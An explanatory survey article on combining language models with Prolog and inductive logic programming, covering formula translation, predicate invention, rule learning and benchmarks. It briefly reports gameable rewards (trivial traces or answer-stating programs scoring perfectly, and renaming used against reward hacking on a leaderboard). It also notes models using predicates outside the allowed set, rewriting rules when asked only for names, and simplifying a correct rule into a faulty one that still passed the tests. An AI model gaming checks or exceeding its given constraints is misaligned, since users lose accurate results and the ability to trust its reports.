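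Error messages don't help much with mistranslations or missing premises. When Pan and colleagues sent Prover9's error messages back to GPT-4, the share of FOLIO translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the share of those that gave the right answer went from 80.4% to 79.9%. Some scoring schemes give credit to formulas just for running. Bui and colleagues, for example, give half a point to a formula that runs but leads to the wrong answer.

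### How accurate translations have become

Measuring translation quality is difficult because two correct formulas can use different predicates. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, avoid this by giving the model the predicates and their meanings, so it only has to build the formula. Z3 then checks whether the formula is logically equivalent to a reference. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, translated 94% of 159 textbook exercises and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO correctly. GPT-4o-mini translated 84% and 73% correctly.

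Some of the failures on FOLIO are errors in the dataset. Brunello and colleagues examined 302 sentences that both OpenAI models consistently got "wrong", and in 93 of them the reference formula was at fault. For "Some musicians love music", the reference is

∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music))

This formula means that there is something which, if it is a musician, loves music. A stone meets the condition because it is not a musician. o3-mini's formula, which uses "and" (∧) instead of the arrow, is correct. So even experts write formulas that run but don't mean what they intended.

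Brunello and colleagues also checked that the models weren't repeating memorised pairs of sentences and formulas. They asked the models to pick the right formula from a list in which up to eight others differed from it by one small edit, such as ∀ in place of ∃. The o3-mini model chose correctly every time for the textbook exercises and 95% of the time for FOLIO.

Suo and Emami (2026), in *Quizzing the Translation*, measure how far a wrong translation is from the right one. For example, FOLIO's experts formalise "Holding companies hold several companies" as "every holding company holds some company". The wrong translation "every holding company holds every company" scores 0.94 out of 1 on an older metric that compares formulas as graphs, because so little of the formula has changed.

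Their method derives two sets of test statements from the reference. A good translation must entail the statements in the first set, which are parts of the reference's meaning, and must not entail those in the second, most of which claim more than the reference does. A theorem prover checks each one. If a translation entails p of the n required statements and f of the forbidden ones, then

score = 2p / (p + n + f)

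The faulty translation entails both required statements (given that companies exist). It also entails two forbidden ones: that every holding company holds every company, and that there is one company they all hold. Its score is 4 / (2 + 2 + 2), or 0.67, and readers can identify the error from the two forbidden statements.

Suo and Emami then tried the method on real output. They had GPT-4.1 translate 150 FOLIO sentences with and without a supplied vocabulary, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B translate them without one. Of the 450 translations, 16 didn't parse, and an expert confirmed errors in 29 of the rest. A parser alone would therefore have missed most of the translations known to be faulty. There may be more, because the expert checked only 121 translations, including all those that another language model had flagged. One translation that turned an "if" into an "if and only if" got a perfect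 score at first, because none of the forbidden statements tested for that error.

Both measures need a reference formula, so they can score a translator on a benchmark but can't check the translation of a new sentence. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), a survey by much of the same team, still lists checking the meaning of new translations as an open problem. A solver can detect when formulas contradict each other, but most mistranslations don't cause a contradiction.

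One of the more promising approaches in the survey has the model write two translations of a sentence into logic and a solver compare them. If they aren't equivalent, the solver produces a situation in which one is true and the other false. For "Only refrigerated trains leave before noon", the situation could be a refrigerated train that leaves at three in the afternoon. The model then only has to judge whether the sentence allows such a train, which is easier than judging a formula. The model still makes the final decision, though, and if both translations contain the same mistake, the solver finds no difference.

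### Checking a decision with a generated program

Some systems use the generated program to check an answer the language model has already given. *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2026) starts with a model's answer to a question, such as a diagnosis of gout. The model also turns a text about the subject into facts and rules, with labels such as time, source and confidence. Rules from the main point of a passage get more weight than rules from its background remarks. An engine then looks for arguments against the diagnosis, and the system flags the answer as a hallucination if the probability that these arguments defeat it exceeds 0.9.

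Galitsky tested this on three sets of 1,000 question–answer pairs, adapted from existing collections of general, medical and everyday questions. The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the checker misses hallucinations or raises false alarms. Compared with an ordinary logic program, the full system raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.85, from 0.57 to 0.81 and from 0.58 to 0.69. On a fourth set, in which patients described their symptoms in their own words, F1 fell from 0.39 to 0.33. Galitsky attributes the drop to vague language and to symptoms that patients imply without naming.

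The three better results warrant some caution. Only 2% of the pairs, about 20 per set, contained a hallucination. Galitsky created these by adding randomly chosen details that didn't fit, whereas real hallucinations are usually more plausible.

If the model wrongly associates a symptom with gout, it may write that error into both the diagnosis and the rules, and the check will pass. A missing premise can also make a reasonable claim look like a hallucination. In one of Galitsky's sample reports, the claim that fever and ankle pain indicate gout counts as defeated because the rule for gout lists only joint pain and swelling, even though gout attacks can cause fever.

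### Reasoning traces written in Prolog

Reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate steps before they answer. If they wrote it in Prolog, a program could check the steps without a separate translation. Haurel (2025), in *Extracting problem-solving knowledge from LLMs with reasoning abilities*, tried this by prompting models to reason only in facts, rules and queries. The test was small, with four models of at most 8 billion parameters, one medical question and ten attempts per model.

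Haurel scored each trace's syntax as roughly 1 minus the number of errors per line, and gave empty traces 0. The two Cogito models averaged 0.36 and 0.24. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 model scored 0.05, and the larger one left its reasoning blank every time. These results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, but they suggest that a model trained to reason in English doesn't necessarily switch to Prolog when asked.

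Haurel plans to train a Cogito model with this score as the reward. The score ignores meaning, so the one-line trace `a.` would get a perfect score. In an English trace that Haurel prints, a model has to name a heart abnormality and chooses pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. The same reasoning would get a perfect score if it were written in flawless Prolog.

*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with ordinary training on examples as ways to teach a small model to write Prolog. In some versions of the experiment the program is the model's final output, and in others the model can call Prolog while it works. Rewards based on running the program can measure more than syntax, but if they depend only on the right answer, a program that just states the answer as a fact would also be rewarded.

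### What a derivation explains

The derivation proves from the four clauses that t7 leaves before noon, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for a clause to reject. But it doesn't show why the language model wrote those clauses. The derivation would be the same whether the model added `fish(cod)` from background knowledge about cod or to support an answer it had already guessed.

How much the derivation explains also depends on where the answer came from. When Logic-LM's solver returns an answer, the derivation shows how the system got from the translation to that answer, but there is no derivation when the system falls back on chain of thought. In LINC, several of the ten translations may lead to the winning answer from different clauses, so one answer can have several derivations, some of which may rest on a mistranslation.

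In Galitsky's system, the language model produces its diagnosis before the engine runs. Deriving gout from the rules would show that the diagnosis is consistent with them, but the model may have reached it in some other way. Similarly, running the rules does not show why a model mistranslates "only" as "every". Finding out requires experiments on the model itself, such as rewording the sentence and checking whether the clause changes.

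## Choosing the predicates and extracting the facts

A rule can only mention what its predicates describe. Suppose a bank's black box rejects some applicants because of their postcode, but no predicate covers postcodes. A learner may produce a rule about income instead, which could fit the decisions almost as well as a postcode rule because people in the same area often earn similar amounts. The rule would then give the wrong reason, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

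Adding every conceivable predicate doesn't solve the problem either. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) point out in another survey, *Inductive logic programming at 30*, that too much irrelevant background knowledge makes learning worse. ILP has therefore traditionally relied on experts to choose predicates by hand, which is slow and expensive. Language models can now do much of this work, including extracting the facts from text or images.

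### From raw text to a vocabulary

*Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2026) divides the work among three language-model agents, the Actor, the Critic and the Translator. The Actor reads a few training samples and drafts the language bias. For descriptions of shoes that are or aren't suitable for business, it might define the target predicate `suitable_for_business` and condition predicates such as `leather` and `expensive`. The Actor also declares what type of thing each predicate applies to and how many variables and conditions a rule may have.

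The Critic looks for missing concepts, irrelevant predicates and predicates that mean nearly the same thing, while ordinary code checks the declarations. The Actor revises its draft for up to five rounds. The Translator then turns each description into facts. For example, "a black formal shoe made of leather" becomes `black(shoe_001)`, `formal_shoes(shoe_001)` and `leather(shoe_001)`.

Finally, an ILP solver called MAXSYNTH searches for the rules. It minimises the total size of the rules plus the number of examples they get wrong, so it can tolerate some bad labels.

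Yang and colleagues tested the system on the shoes and on Zendo, a game about scenes made of several pieces, where a rule may depend on how the pieces relate, such as a blue piece touching a red one. They compared it with two methods in which the language model proposes the hypothesis itself. HypoGeniC does this in English, and Iterative Hypothesis Refinement (IHR) can do it in program code. There were 100 samples per run, with 10% of the training labels flipped. The accuracies in per cent were:

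| Language model | Yang and colleagues: shoes | Zendo | HypoGeniC: shoes | Zendo | IHR: shoes | Zendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 76.7 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 96.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.3 | 81.3 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.9 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 46.7 | failed | failed |

The ILP system did best on Zendo with every model, but IHR beat it on the shoes by 7 to 10 points whenever IHR worked at all. Each figure comes from three runs with 20 test samples each, so small gaps mean little. The ILP system's clearest advantage is that changing the language model hardly affected its results, presumably because all four models could supply adequate predicates and facts, which the solver then turned into rules.

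Because the solver favours short programs, it can omit conditions that belong in the rule. In the paper's example rule set for the shoes, any expensive formal shoe is suitable, although the rule that produced the labels also required black leather. Each extra condition makes the program larger, so MAXSYNTH leaves it out unless it prevents more than one error.

These tasks hardly test the choice of predicates. A program generated the shoe descriptions by filling in templates with a colour, style, material, price and level of comfort, so every sentence contains the words needed for the predicates.

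Gordon (2025), in *Automated Formalization of William Shakespeare’s Venus and Adonis Using Large Language Models*, formalized a much harder text. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, split the poem into 1,817 simple sentences and turned each into one fact, adding a predicate whenever it judged the existing ones insufficient. It produced 939 predicates, including both `amazed_by` and `is_amazed_by`, and used 72% of them only once. A predicate that occurs in a single fact is almost useless for learning general rules, because a general rule has to cover several cases.

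### Inventing a predicate

Sometimes a rule needs a concept that appears nowhere in the descriptions. Adding a predicate for it is called predicate invention. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021) gives a formal definition. If ps(P) is the set of predicate names in a program P, then a hypothesis H contains an invented predicate when

ps(H) \ ps(B ∪ E+ ∪ E−) ≠ ∅

Predicate invention occurs when at least one predicate in the hypothesis appears in neither the background knowledge nor the examples. It is necessary if the learner can't find a solution without it, and useful if it leads to a better solution, which here means a program with fewer literals (conclusions and conditions).

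Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, give an example in which the background knowledge contains only `mother` and `father`:

```
grandparent(X, Z) :- inv(X, Y), inv(Y, Z).
inv(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
inv(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
```

This program has seven literals. Without `inv`, the learner would need four rules, one for each combination of mother and father, with twelve literals in total. So inventing `inv` is useful but not necessary. A person can tell that `inv` means "parent", but an ordinary ILP system cannot.

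A learner also has to decide when to invent a predicate, how many arguments to give it and in what order. Cropper and colleagues report that most systems that can invent predicates need a user to supply rule templates or declare the new predicates' arguments. Programs such as AM and EURISKO generated new concepts in the 1970s and 1980s, but King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still considers inventing concepts that a machine's designers didn't specify an unresolved challenge.

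### ADVENT

*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this task to a language model and uses Prolog to check its proposals. The system first runs a quick representation check to test whether the existing predicates are enough. It samples 10% of the examples and uses 1% of the positive examples in that sample as starting points. It searches from each one for a rule that contains variables but no particular values. Such a rule can require two cars to have the same shape, but it can't require a car to be triangular. If every search produces only a clause that restates its starting example, ADVENT prompts the language model for new predicates.

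This check can raise a false alarm. For the six trains, `colour` and `len` are sufficient, but the correct rule depends on the values `red` and `short`. Without values, t1 looks the same as t4, since each has one car with some colour and some length. t2 and t3 also look the same as t6, so ADVENT would start inventing predicates it doesn't need.

In the invention loop, the language model receives five positive and two negative examples, the existing predicates, and a pool of predicates from earlier tasks. It writes one or more new definitions in Prolog, along with their argument types. Prolog checks them in two layers:

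1. It loads each definition and looks for errors, undefined predicates and conditions that nothing can satisfy. The model gets back the specific error message.
2. It runs each definition on a sample of positive and negative examples and lists the results by group. A predicate such as "has a red car" gives true or false for each train, and a predicate with more arguments gives the values that satisfy it.

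The model can then revise its definitions, with at most three rounds in all. ADVENT repeats the representation check and records the task as a failure if the check fails again. If the check passes, the ILP system Aleph searches for the final rule, now with particular values allowed. A successful rule goes into the pool along with any invented predicates that contributed to it, so later definitions can build on them.

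### Poker hands disguised as trains

Yu and colleagues tested ADVENT on nine kinds of poker hand, from one pair to royal flush. They turned each hand into a train and each card into a car, with the suit as the car's shape and the rank as its load number, to keep the language models from using what they know about poker. When asked what the data described, a model consistently answered "Michalski's trains". When the data used neutral names such as X1 and X2 instead, it recognised poker immediately.

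Seven models each attempted the nine concepts five times, for 45 trials per model. A trial succeeded only if the model produced the correct rule.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone, no fixed card positions | 0 of 9 concepts |
| Aleph alone, fixed card positions | 6 of 9 concepts |
| Invention without checking | 58% of trials |
| Invention with the model criticising its own work | 73% |
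| Invention with Prolog checking (ADVENT) | 80% |
| ADVENT without the pool | 67% |

The two results for Aleph alone differ because of how a rule refers to cards. With fixed positions, the first and second cards are always different cards, so Aleph can describe a pair with ten rules, one for each two positions. Without them, a rule that asks for two cards of the same rank may pick the same card twice, and so every hand qualifies. The language models added the missing condition, `C1 \= C2` (shown here in poker terms):

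```
has_duplicate_rank(Hand) :-
    exist_card(Hand, C1), exist_card(Hand, C2),
    C1 \= C2,
    rank(C1, R), rank(C2, R).
```

An expert could have made pairs learnable by adding one predicate for "different". The score of 0 out of 9 is therefore partly due to a very small starting vocabulary, which makes the contrast with the fixed-position score of 6 out of 9 less striking.

Straights required the model to invent more. In the published example, it defined the lowest and highest ranks in a hand, then defined the ranks as consecutive if the highest is four above the lowest and no rank repeats. This definition misses the straight from ten to ace, because the ace has rank 1 in the data. Aleph found the exception in the examples and added a second rule for it.

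Checking in Prolog helped weaker models most. It raised the success rate of MiMo-V2-Omni from 31% to 93% and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 51% to 87%. In one attempt to learn the poker hand "one pair", a model proposed a predicate for cards that share a suit. Prolog's results showed that the predicate was also true of negative examples. The model then wrote a predicate that listed each card's suit and rank, which made the repeated ranks in the positive examples obvious. Self-criticism provides no such results, and it lowered QwQ-32B's score from 62% to 49%. Still, the overall gap between the two methods is modest. The 95% intervals are 68–78% for self-criticism and 76–84% for Prolog checking, which did better for five of the seven models.

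The pool helped most with hands that combine earlier concepts. Success on straight flushes, which are straights in which all cards share a suit, rose from 63% to 94%. But success on ordinary flushes fell from 100% to 91%, perhaps because the extra predicates were a distraction. Older systems that keep everything they learn have the same problem. Cropper and colleagues describe one older system, Forgetgol, that deliberately removes some learned programs. ADVENT shows the model the whole pool, which will become harder as the pool grows. It is also unclear how well the method works outside poker, where experts may not agree on the correct rule.

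### Facts from incident reports and aircraft movements

Yu and colleagues started with correct facts. Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, had to extract theirs from messy sources to learn rules for dangerous situations on airport runways. A language model extracted positive examples from accident and incident reports. A vision-language model, which can interpret images, extracted negative examples from pictures of airports with the paths of aircraft in routine traffic drawn on them.

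Here experts fixed the vocabulary in advance. Ten of its 13 entries, such as `landing_runway` and `cross_runway`, describe a scene. The models could only fill in the facts and the declarations that go with these predicates.

World2Rules then filters the results at four levels:

1. It checks that each extraction is well formed and makes sense, and discards it after three failed attempts.
2. It pairs each report with one routine scene and runs Popper, an ILP system, on the pair. If Popper can't find a rule that is complete and consistent, World2Rules discards the pair.
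3. It combines the remaining pairs one at a time. A new pair stays only if Popper can still find rules that classify every accepted example correctly. If not, World2Rules removes examples from the new pair until Popper succeeds, or drops the pair altogether. If it loses too many pairs, it starts again in a different order.
4. It deletes any rule that covers less than a fifth as many positive examples as the rule that covers the most.

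One of the 15 rules learned from 300 reports was:

```
collision(V0, V1) :- landing_runway(V1, V2), cross_runway(V0, V2).
```

It flags a danger when one aircraft is crossing a runway while another is landing on it. On 44 dangerous and 44 safe examples, the rules raised no false alarms and found 88.6% of the dangers, for an F1 of 94.0%. Running Popper once on all the extracted data, with only the final deletion step, gave an F1 of 50.8%. Rules that GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports, without the routine traffic, scored 70.4%.

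The filtering clearly helped, but the researchers wrote the facts for the test scenarios by hand. The scores therefore measure how good the rules are when the facts are right. In practice, a model would have to extract the facts about each new situation, and its errors would lower the scores.

A filter based on consistency can also discard correct facts and rules. The third level treats the pairs it accepted earlier as correct, so if one of them contains an error, World2Rules may reject a correct report that conflicts with it. The fourth level can delete a rule for a rare but real danger. Wang and colleagues prove that deleting rules can't create false alarms on the accepted negative examples, but they acknowledge that the remaining rules may no longer cover every positive example.

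### Names that misdescribe their definitions

Consistently renaming an invented predicate doesn't change a Prolog program's answers. But people rely on names when they read the program, and ADVENT's language model uses them, along with the definitions, to identify relevant predicates in the pool.

Gentili and colleagues tested whether language models can name predicates such as `inv`. They hid the names in small programs about families, arithmetic and other subjects, asked seven models to suggest names, and had four of the models score the suggestions. Fourteen people also scored most of the suggestions. The best models did well on familiar concepts such as "grandparent", and GPT-4o named 15 of the 16 arithmetic predicates correctly.

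The one predicate GPT-4o misnamed meant "is a divisor of". GPT-4o called it `is_divisible`, and two other models made the same mistake. That name reverses the relation, since 3 is a divisor of 12 but isn't divisible by 12. The model judges gave the "divisible" names an average of 0.75 out of 1 and the correct `isDivisor` only 0.5, while the human judges preferred `isDivisor`. A second language model is therefore a weak safeguard, because it may rate the same wrong name highly.

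The approach didn't work on 24 predicates from a chemistry program, where the researchers couldn't tell whether many of the suggested names were meaningful. The test was unusually hard because nearly all the original names were hidden. Some models also rewrote the rules when asked only for names, which is worse than suggesting a bad name because it can change what the program derives.

A name that people choose can mislead too. In the poker experiment, the negative examples for each hand came only from lower-ranked hands. This makes the following rule correct for one pair:

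```
one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand).
```

But a full house also has duplicate ranks, so the rule covers it. The invented name, `has_duplicate_rank`, is accurate, while `one_pair` means "at least one pair". Similarly, `collision` in World2Rules covers near misses and other cases in which aircraft come too close. A reader has to check the definition, and sometimes the examples behind it, to know what such a predicate means.

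### How a wrong fact becomes a clean rule

Some extraction errors are easy to notice. If a model records the only car of t1 as long, t1 has the same description as t4 but the opposite label, and no general rule can separate them. An error that makes the data simpler is more dangerous. Suppose the two long red cars, in t4 and t6, are darker than the others, and the model records both as brown. The only cars still recorded as red are then in t1, t2 and t3, and the learner finds this rule:

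```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), colour(C, red).
```

The rule is complete and consistent with the extracted facts, and it is shorter than the true rule. World2Rules' consistency filters wouldn't remove it, because these facts don't conflict. But the rule is wrong about the real trains t4 and t6. If the labels came from a black box, the rule would also describe the black box's behaviour incorrectly, however well it scored on the extracted data.

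Yang and colleagues' noise tests don't cover this kind of error. The tests flipped labels at random and left the descriptions intact, so most examples still fit the right rule. A language model that misreads a phrase is likely to misread it the same way every time, so its errors form a pattern that a learner can pick up.

The best protection against extraction errors is to compare a sample of the facts with the original text. Gordon's system makes this easy because it stores an English sentence beside each fact. In the first stanza of the poem, the sentence "Adonis did not believe in love" is paired with the fact `believes_in(ADONIS, LOVE)`. Anyone who reads both can see that the model dropped the "not", but a rule learner receives only the fact.

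## Inducing rules from examples with a Prolog checker

Once the predicates and facts are in place, a learner still has to find a rule. Even six trains allow thousands of candidate rules, but each is easy to test because Prolog can determine which examples it covers, or entails. Many systems therefore repeatedly generate a hypothesis, test it in Prolog, and use the way it failed to decide what to try next. In older systems, a solver generates the hypotheses by working through every possibility. A language model can now propose them instead, usually in far fewer attempts.

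### How Popper narrows the search

*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) described the loop and introduced Popper, the ILP system that World2Rules uses. The system is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by refuting hypotheses.

They also worked out how large the search can get. With v variables and predicates of at most a arguments, each predicate can appear in at most vᵃ ways. If b predicates may serve as conditions and a rule may have up to m conditions, the number of possible rules for one target predicate is at most

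vᵃ × [C(b·vᵃ, 1) + C(b·vᵃ, 2) + … + C(b·vᵃ, m)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Popper's rules contain only variables, so `colour(C, red)` has to become `red(C)`. The trains then need six condition predicates: `has_car`, `red`, `blue`, `green`, `short` and `long`. Two variables and three conditions are enough for the true rule, and they already allow up to 9,296 rules. If a program may contain two rules, the limit rises to about 43 million programs.

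To generate programs, Popper uses a solver for answer set programming, a language in which a user states constraints and the solver finds whatever satisfies them. Each solution encodes one program. Popper starts with the smallest programs and tests each in Prolog. When one fails, Popper adds a constraint that excludes others that must fail for the same reason:

- If a program covers a negative example, it is too general. Popper discards every program that is more general still, for example because it has an extra rule.
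- If a program misses a positive example, it is too specific. Popper discards every program that is more specific still, for example because it has an extra condition.

Popper compares the generality of rules by their form alone. One rule is at least as general as another if its variables can be replaced so that all its parts occur in the other. Popper can therefore discard programs without running them.

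On the six trains, Popper might begin with rules about one property of one car:

| Eastbound if some car is... | Trains covered | Too general | Too specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | t1, t2, t3, t4, t6 | yes | no |
| short | t1, t2, t3, t5, t6 | yes | no |
| long | t2, t3, t4, t6 | yes | yes |
| blue | t2, t5, t6 | yes | yes |
| green | t3 | no | yes |

In these five tests, the rules about long, blue and green cars each miss a positive example, so adding conditions to them can't help. Nine of the ten ways to combine two of the five properties in one car include long, blue or green. Only "red and short" is left, so the sixth test finds the true rule. Popper would have tried rules about two cars and programs with two rules later, because they are longer.

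If a rule covers no positive example, Popper also discards larger programs that contain it, because removing the rule would lose nothing. The exception is recursive programs, in which one rule relies on the conclusions of another. Cropper and Morel give the example of finding the last element of a list. A rule that works only for one-element lists covers none of the examples if they all have longer lists, yet a recursive program needs that rule to finish. Popper therefore applies this constraint only where no rule depends on another.

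*Learning Logic Programs by Explaining Failures* (2021) describes a learner that prunes more by finding which part of a program caused the failure. Suppose the learner tests the rule "some car is green and long" and finds that the rule misses t1. The green condition alone is enough to miss t1, so the learner can discard every rule that requires a green car, including those that don't mention length.

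Popper tests smaller programs before larger ones and never discards the smallest solution, so the first program that passes is as small as possible. But the 2020 version needs perfect labels. If one train is mislabelled, Popper may find a needlessly complicated rule or none at all. Later extensions can handle some errors.

### A language model in place of the solver

Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, keep the loop but replace the solver with a language model. The first prompt contains:

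- instructions to write a simple Prolog hypothesis that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones
- the target predicate and the predicates allowed as conditions
- the complete background knowledge
- all the examples
- a request for three candidates: the simplest one, a more specific one, and one with a different structure

The prompt also includes an instruction to describe the pattern in one sentence before giving the candidates, and a warning about common mistakes, such as a variable with no connection to the rest of the rule. Popper needs limits on the number of variables, conditions and rules, but ALBI doesn't set any.

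SWI-Prolog then tests the three candidates. If none of them solves the task, ALBI takes the one with the best score and classifies its failure as too general, too specific or a syntax error. The next prompt gives the model this candidate, its results, and some of the examples it got wrong, together with the facts about them. For the trains, the message might look like this:

```
Best candidate:  eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), colour(C, red).
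Result:          3 of 3 positives, 2 of 3 negatives (TOO_GENERAL)
Wrongly covered: t4
Facts:           has_car(t4, c6). colour(c6, red). len(c6, long).
Propose three new candidates.
```

This message serves the same purpose as Popper's constraints, which prevent Popper from generating excluded programs, but the language model may still propose the same faulty rule again. ALBI stops after 20 rounds.

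Some tasks need several rules. If the best candidate covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, ALBI locks its clauses, removes the positive examples they cover, and starts again on the rest. Suppose the model proposes "a red car and a green car", which covers only t3. ALBI locks that rule and asks for one that covers t1 and t2. If the model then finds the true rule, the program is:

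```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), colour(C, red),
                has_car(T, D), colour(D, green).
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), colour(C, red), len(C, short).
```

The program fits all six trains, but its first clause is unnecessary. It would also misclassify a westbound train with a long red car and a green one. Cropper and Morel similarly complain that older ILP systems that build programs one clause at a time tend to learn overly specific rules.

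A final simplification step can remove such clauses. ALBI asks the model for a simpler version three times, tests each answer in Prolog, and keeps the simplest program that still fits the examples. This step can also introduce errors. In one task, GPT 5.4 Pro changed a correct rule into a faulty one that passed the tests.

### How ALBI scores a rule

ALBI's score depends on r, the share of positive examples that a hypothesis covers, and FP, the number of negative examples it covers:

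- If FP = 0, score = 100 + 100r, rounded down
- If FP > 0, score = F1 / (1 + FP)

F1 is 2pr / (p + r), where p is the share of the covered examples that are positive. The rule "has a red car" covers all three positive examples and two negative ones, so p = 3/5 and r = 1. Its F1 is 0.75, and dividing by 3 gives a score of 0.25.

| Eastbound if the train has... | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Score |
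|---|---|---|---|
| a single car both red and short | 3 | 0 | 200 |
| a red car and a green car | 1 | 0 | 133 |
| a yellow car | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| a red car | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |

The third rule covers nothing, because no train has a yellow car, yet it scores 400 times as much as the rule about red cars, which is one condition away from the true rule. The formula gives 100 points for covering no negative examples, even if the rule covers no positive ones. A rule that covers a negative example always scores less than 0.5, because its F1 is below 1 and the formula divides it by at least 2. Aleph's default score, positives covered minus negatives covered, ranks the two rules more sensibly, with 1 for red cars and 0 for yellow ones.

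The flaw could waste a round. Suppose the model's three candidates are about yellow cars, red cars and short cars. The yellow rule is selected but covers no examples, so ALBI has nothing to lock. In the published pseudocode, the next prompt would repeat the opening prompt, and the model would get no feedback that the red rule fails only on t4 and t6. Giving the 100 points only to hypotheses that cover at least one positive example would fix this.

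### Fewer rounds but more time

Benterki and colleagues tested ALBI on 30 tasks from Popper's own benchmark collection. The tasks include writing list programs, learning the rules of games, planning for robots and playing Zendo, and none of the examples are mislabelled. The averages per task were:

| System | Tasks solved | Rounds | Seconds | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 30 of 30 | 6.8 | 82 | 2.7 |
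| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.7 | 334 | 2.8 |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 30 | 1.5 | 398 | 2.9 |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.4 | 1,632 | 2.8 |

The language models needed far fewer rounds, but each round took much longer, so ALBI took 4 to 20 times as long as Popper overall. One task, 1d_flip, took Popper 1,186 seconds, nearly half of its total time on all 30 tasks. All three language models solved it in one or two rounds. A language model may therefore be most useful where an exhaustive search has to go through very many programs, while Popper is the better choice for small tasks.

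The feedback was also useful. The paper reports that 40% of the tasks took more than one round, although it also says that the models solved the vast majority at the first attempt.

When every system scores 100%, the benchmark can't show which is best. The tasks are also public, so some may have been in the models' training data. However, the models still solved all 30 when the predicates had meaningless names.

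The comparison with Popper isn't quite like for like either, because the models sometimes ignored the language bias. In one Zendo task, ALBI used the inequality sign `\=`, which was not among the allowed predicates, and found a solution in 4 rounds. Popper couldn't use the sign and needed 26. GPT 5.4 Pro also simplified programs by switching to Prolog's own list notation. For example, it shortened

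```
f(A) :- head(A, B), even(B), tail(A, C), f(C).
```

to `f([A|B]) :- even(A), f(B).`

This version has fewer conditions and means the same, but Popper could not have produced it. This freedom is harmless in a list program, but it matters more if someone has restricted the predicates on purpose, for example to limit an explanation to the information a black box received. ALBI includes the restriction in the prompt but doesn't enforce it, so a user would need to check separately which predicates appear in the result.

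### Long chains and harder trains

Two years earlier, the same combination worked much less well. In *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, Gandarela, Carvalho and Freitas (2024) also had language models write Prolog rules, then gave them the test results and the misclassified examples as feedback. They generated 105 artificial datasets, varying the structure of the rules and the amount of noisy and missing data.

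The models had most trouble with chains, in which a rule follows a series of relations from one thing to the next. Here is an invented example:

```
delayed(T) :- engine(T, E), depot(E, D), district(D, R), snow(R).
```

To discover this rule, a learner has to trace each train to its engine, the engine to its depot, and the depot to its district. Chains have the simplest structure of the types Gandarela and colleagues tested, and Popper solved them more consistently than most other types, but no language model matched Popper on them at every noise level. Gandarela and colleagues conclude that long chains were a bigger obstacle for the models than complicated rule structures.

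Noise and missing data also hurt performance. On rules with branching dependencies, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.22 when the rates of both rose from 10% to 30%. More feedback brought no overall improvement after three rounds. All of GPT-4o's errors were logical, such as using predicates that didn't exist, while the much smaller Gemma-7B never produced valid Prolog. These models are now several generations old. The researchers also put them at a disadvantage by deleting any recursive rules the models wrote, even though some tasks called for recursion.

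Helff and colleagues used their task generator to build SLR-Bench, a set of train problems with 20 levels of difficulty. For each task, the generator picks a hidden rule, then creates random trains and labels them by that rule until it has enough eastbound and westbound examples. At levels 1 to 5, the two groups are nearly identical except in the features that the rule mentions, which makes the rule easier to spot. From level 6, the trains also differ in many irrelevant ways, and a language model writes 30% of the rules. Such rules can involve counting, arithmetic or conditions on every car, such as "every long car is red or blue".

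Each model gets one attempt per task and no feedback from Prolog. In the original 2025 results, GPT-4o wrote valid Prolog every time but solved only 29% of the tasks at levels 6 to 10 and none at levels 16 to 20. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, solved 93% of the tasks at levels 6 to 10 and 45% at levels 16 to 20. Running o3 on 1,000 tasks cost $207.

When Helff and colleagues sorted one DeepSeek model's answers by length, they found that the model had solved 96% of the tasks in the shortest tenth and none in the longest three tenths. They take this as a sign that long reasoning often goes wrong. But harder tasks also tend to need longer reasoning, so length may not have caused the failures.

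A newer table of scores is available from AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which the benchmark's developers maintain. It counts a rule as correct only if it still works after the trains and cars get new names. The scores in per cent include:

| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 50 | 81.8 |
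| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 100 | 98 | 71 | 54 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 99 | 85 | 52 | 28 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 31 | 2 | 1 | 32.2 |

The list doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so the best achievable score may now be considerably higher. Benterki and colleagues tested ALBI on tasks that every system solved. Testing it on SLR-Bench would have been more informative.

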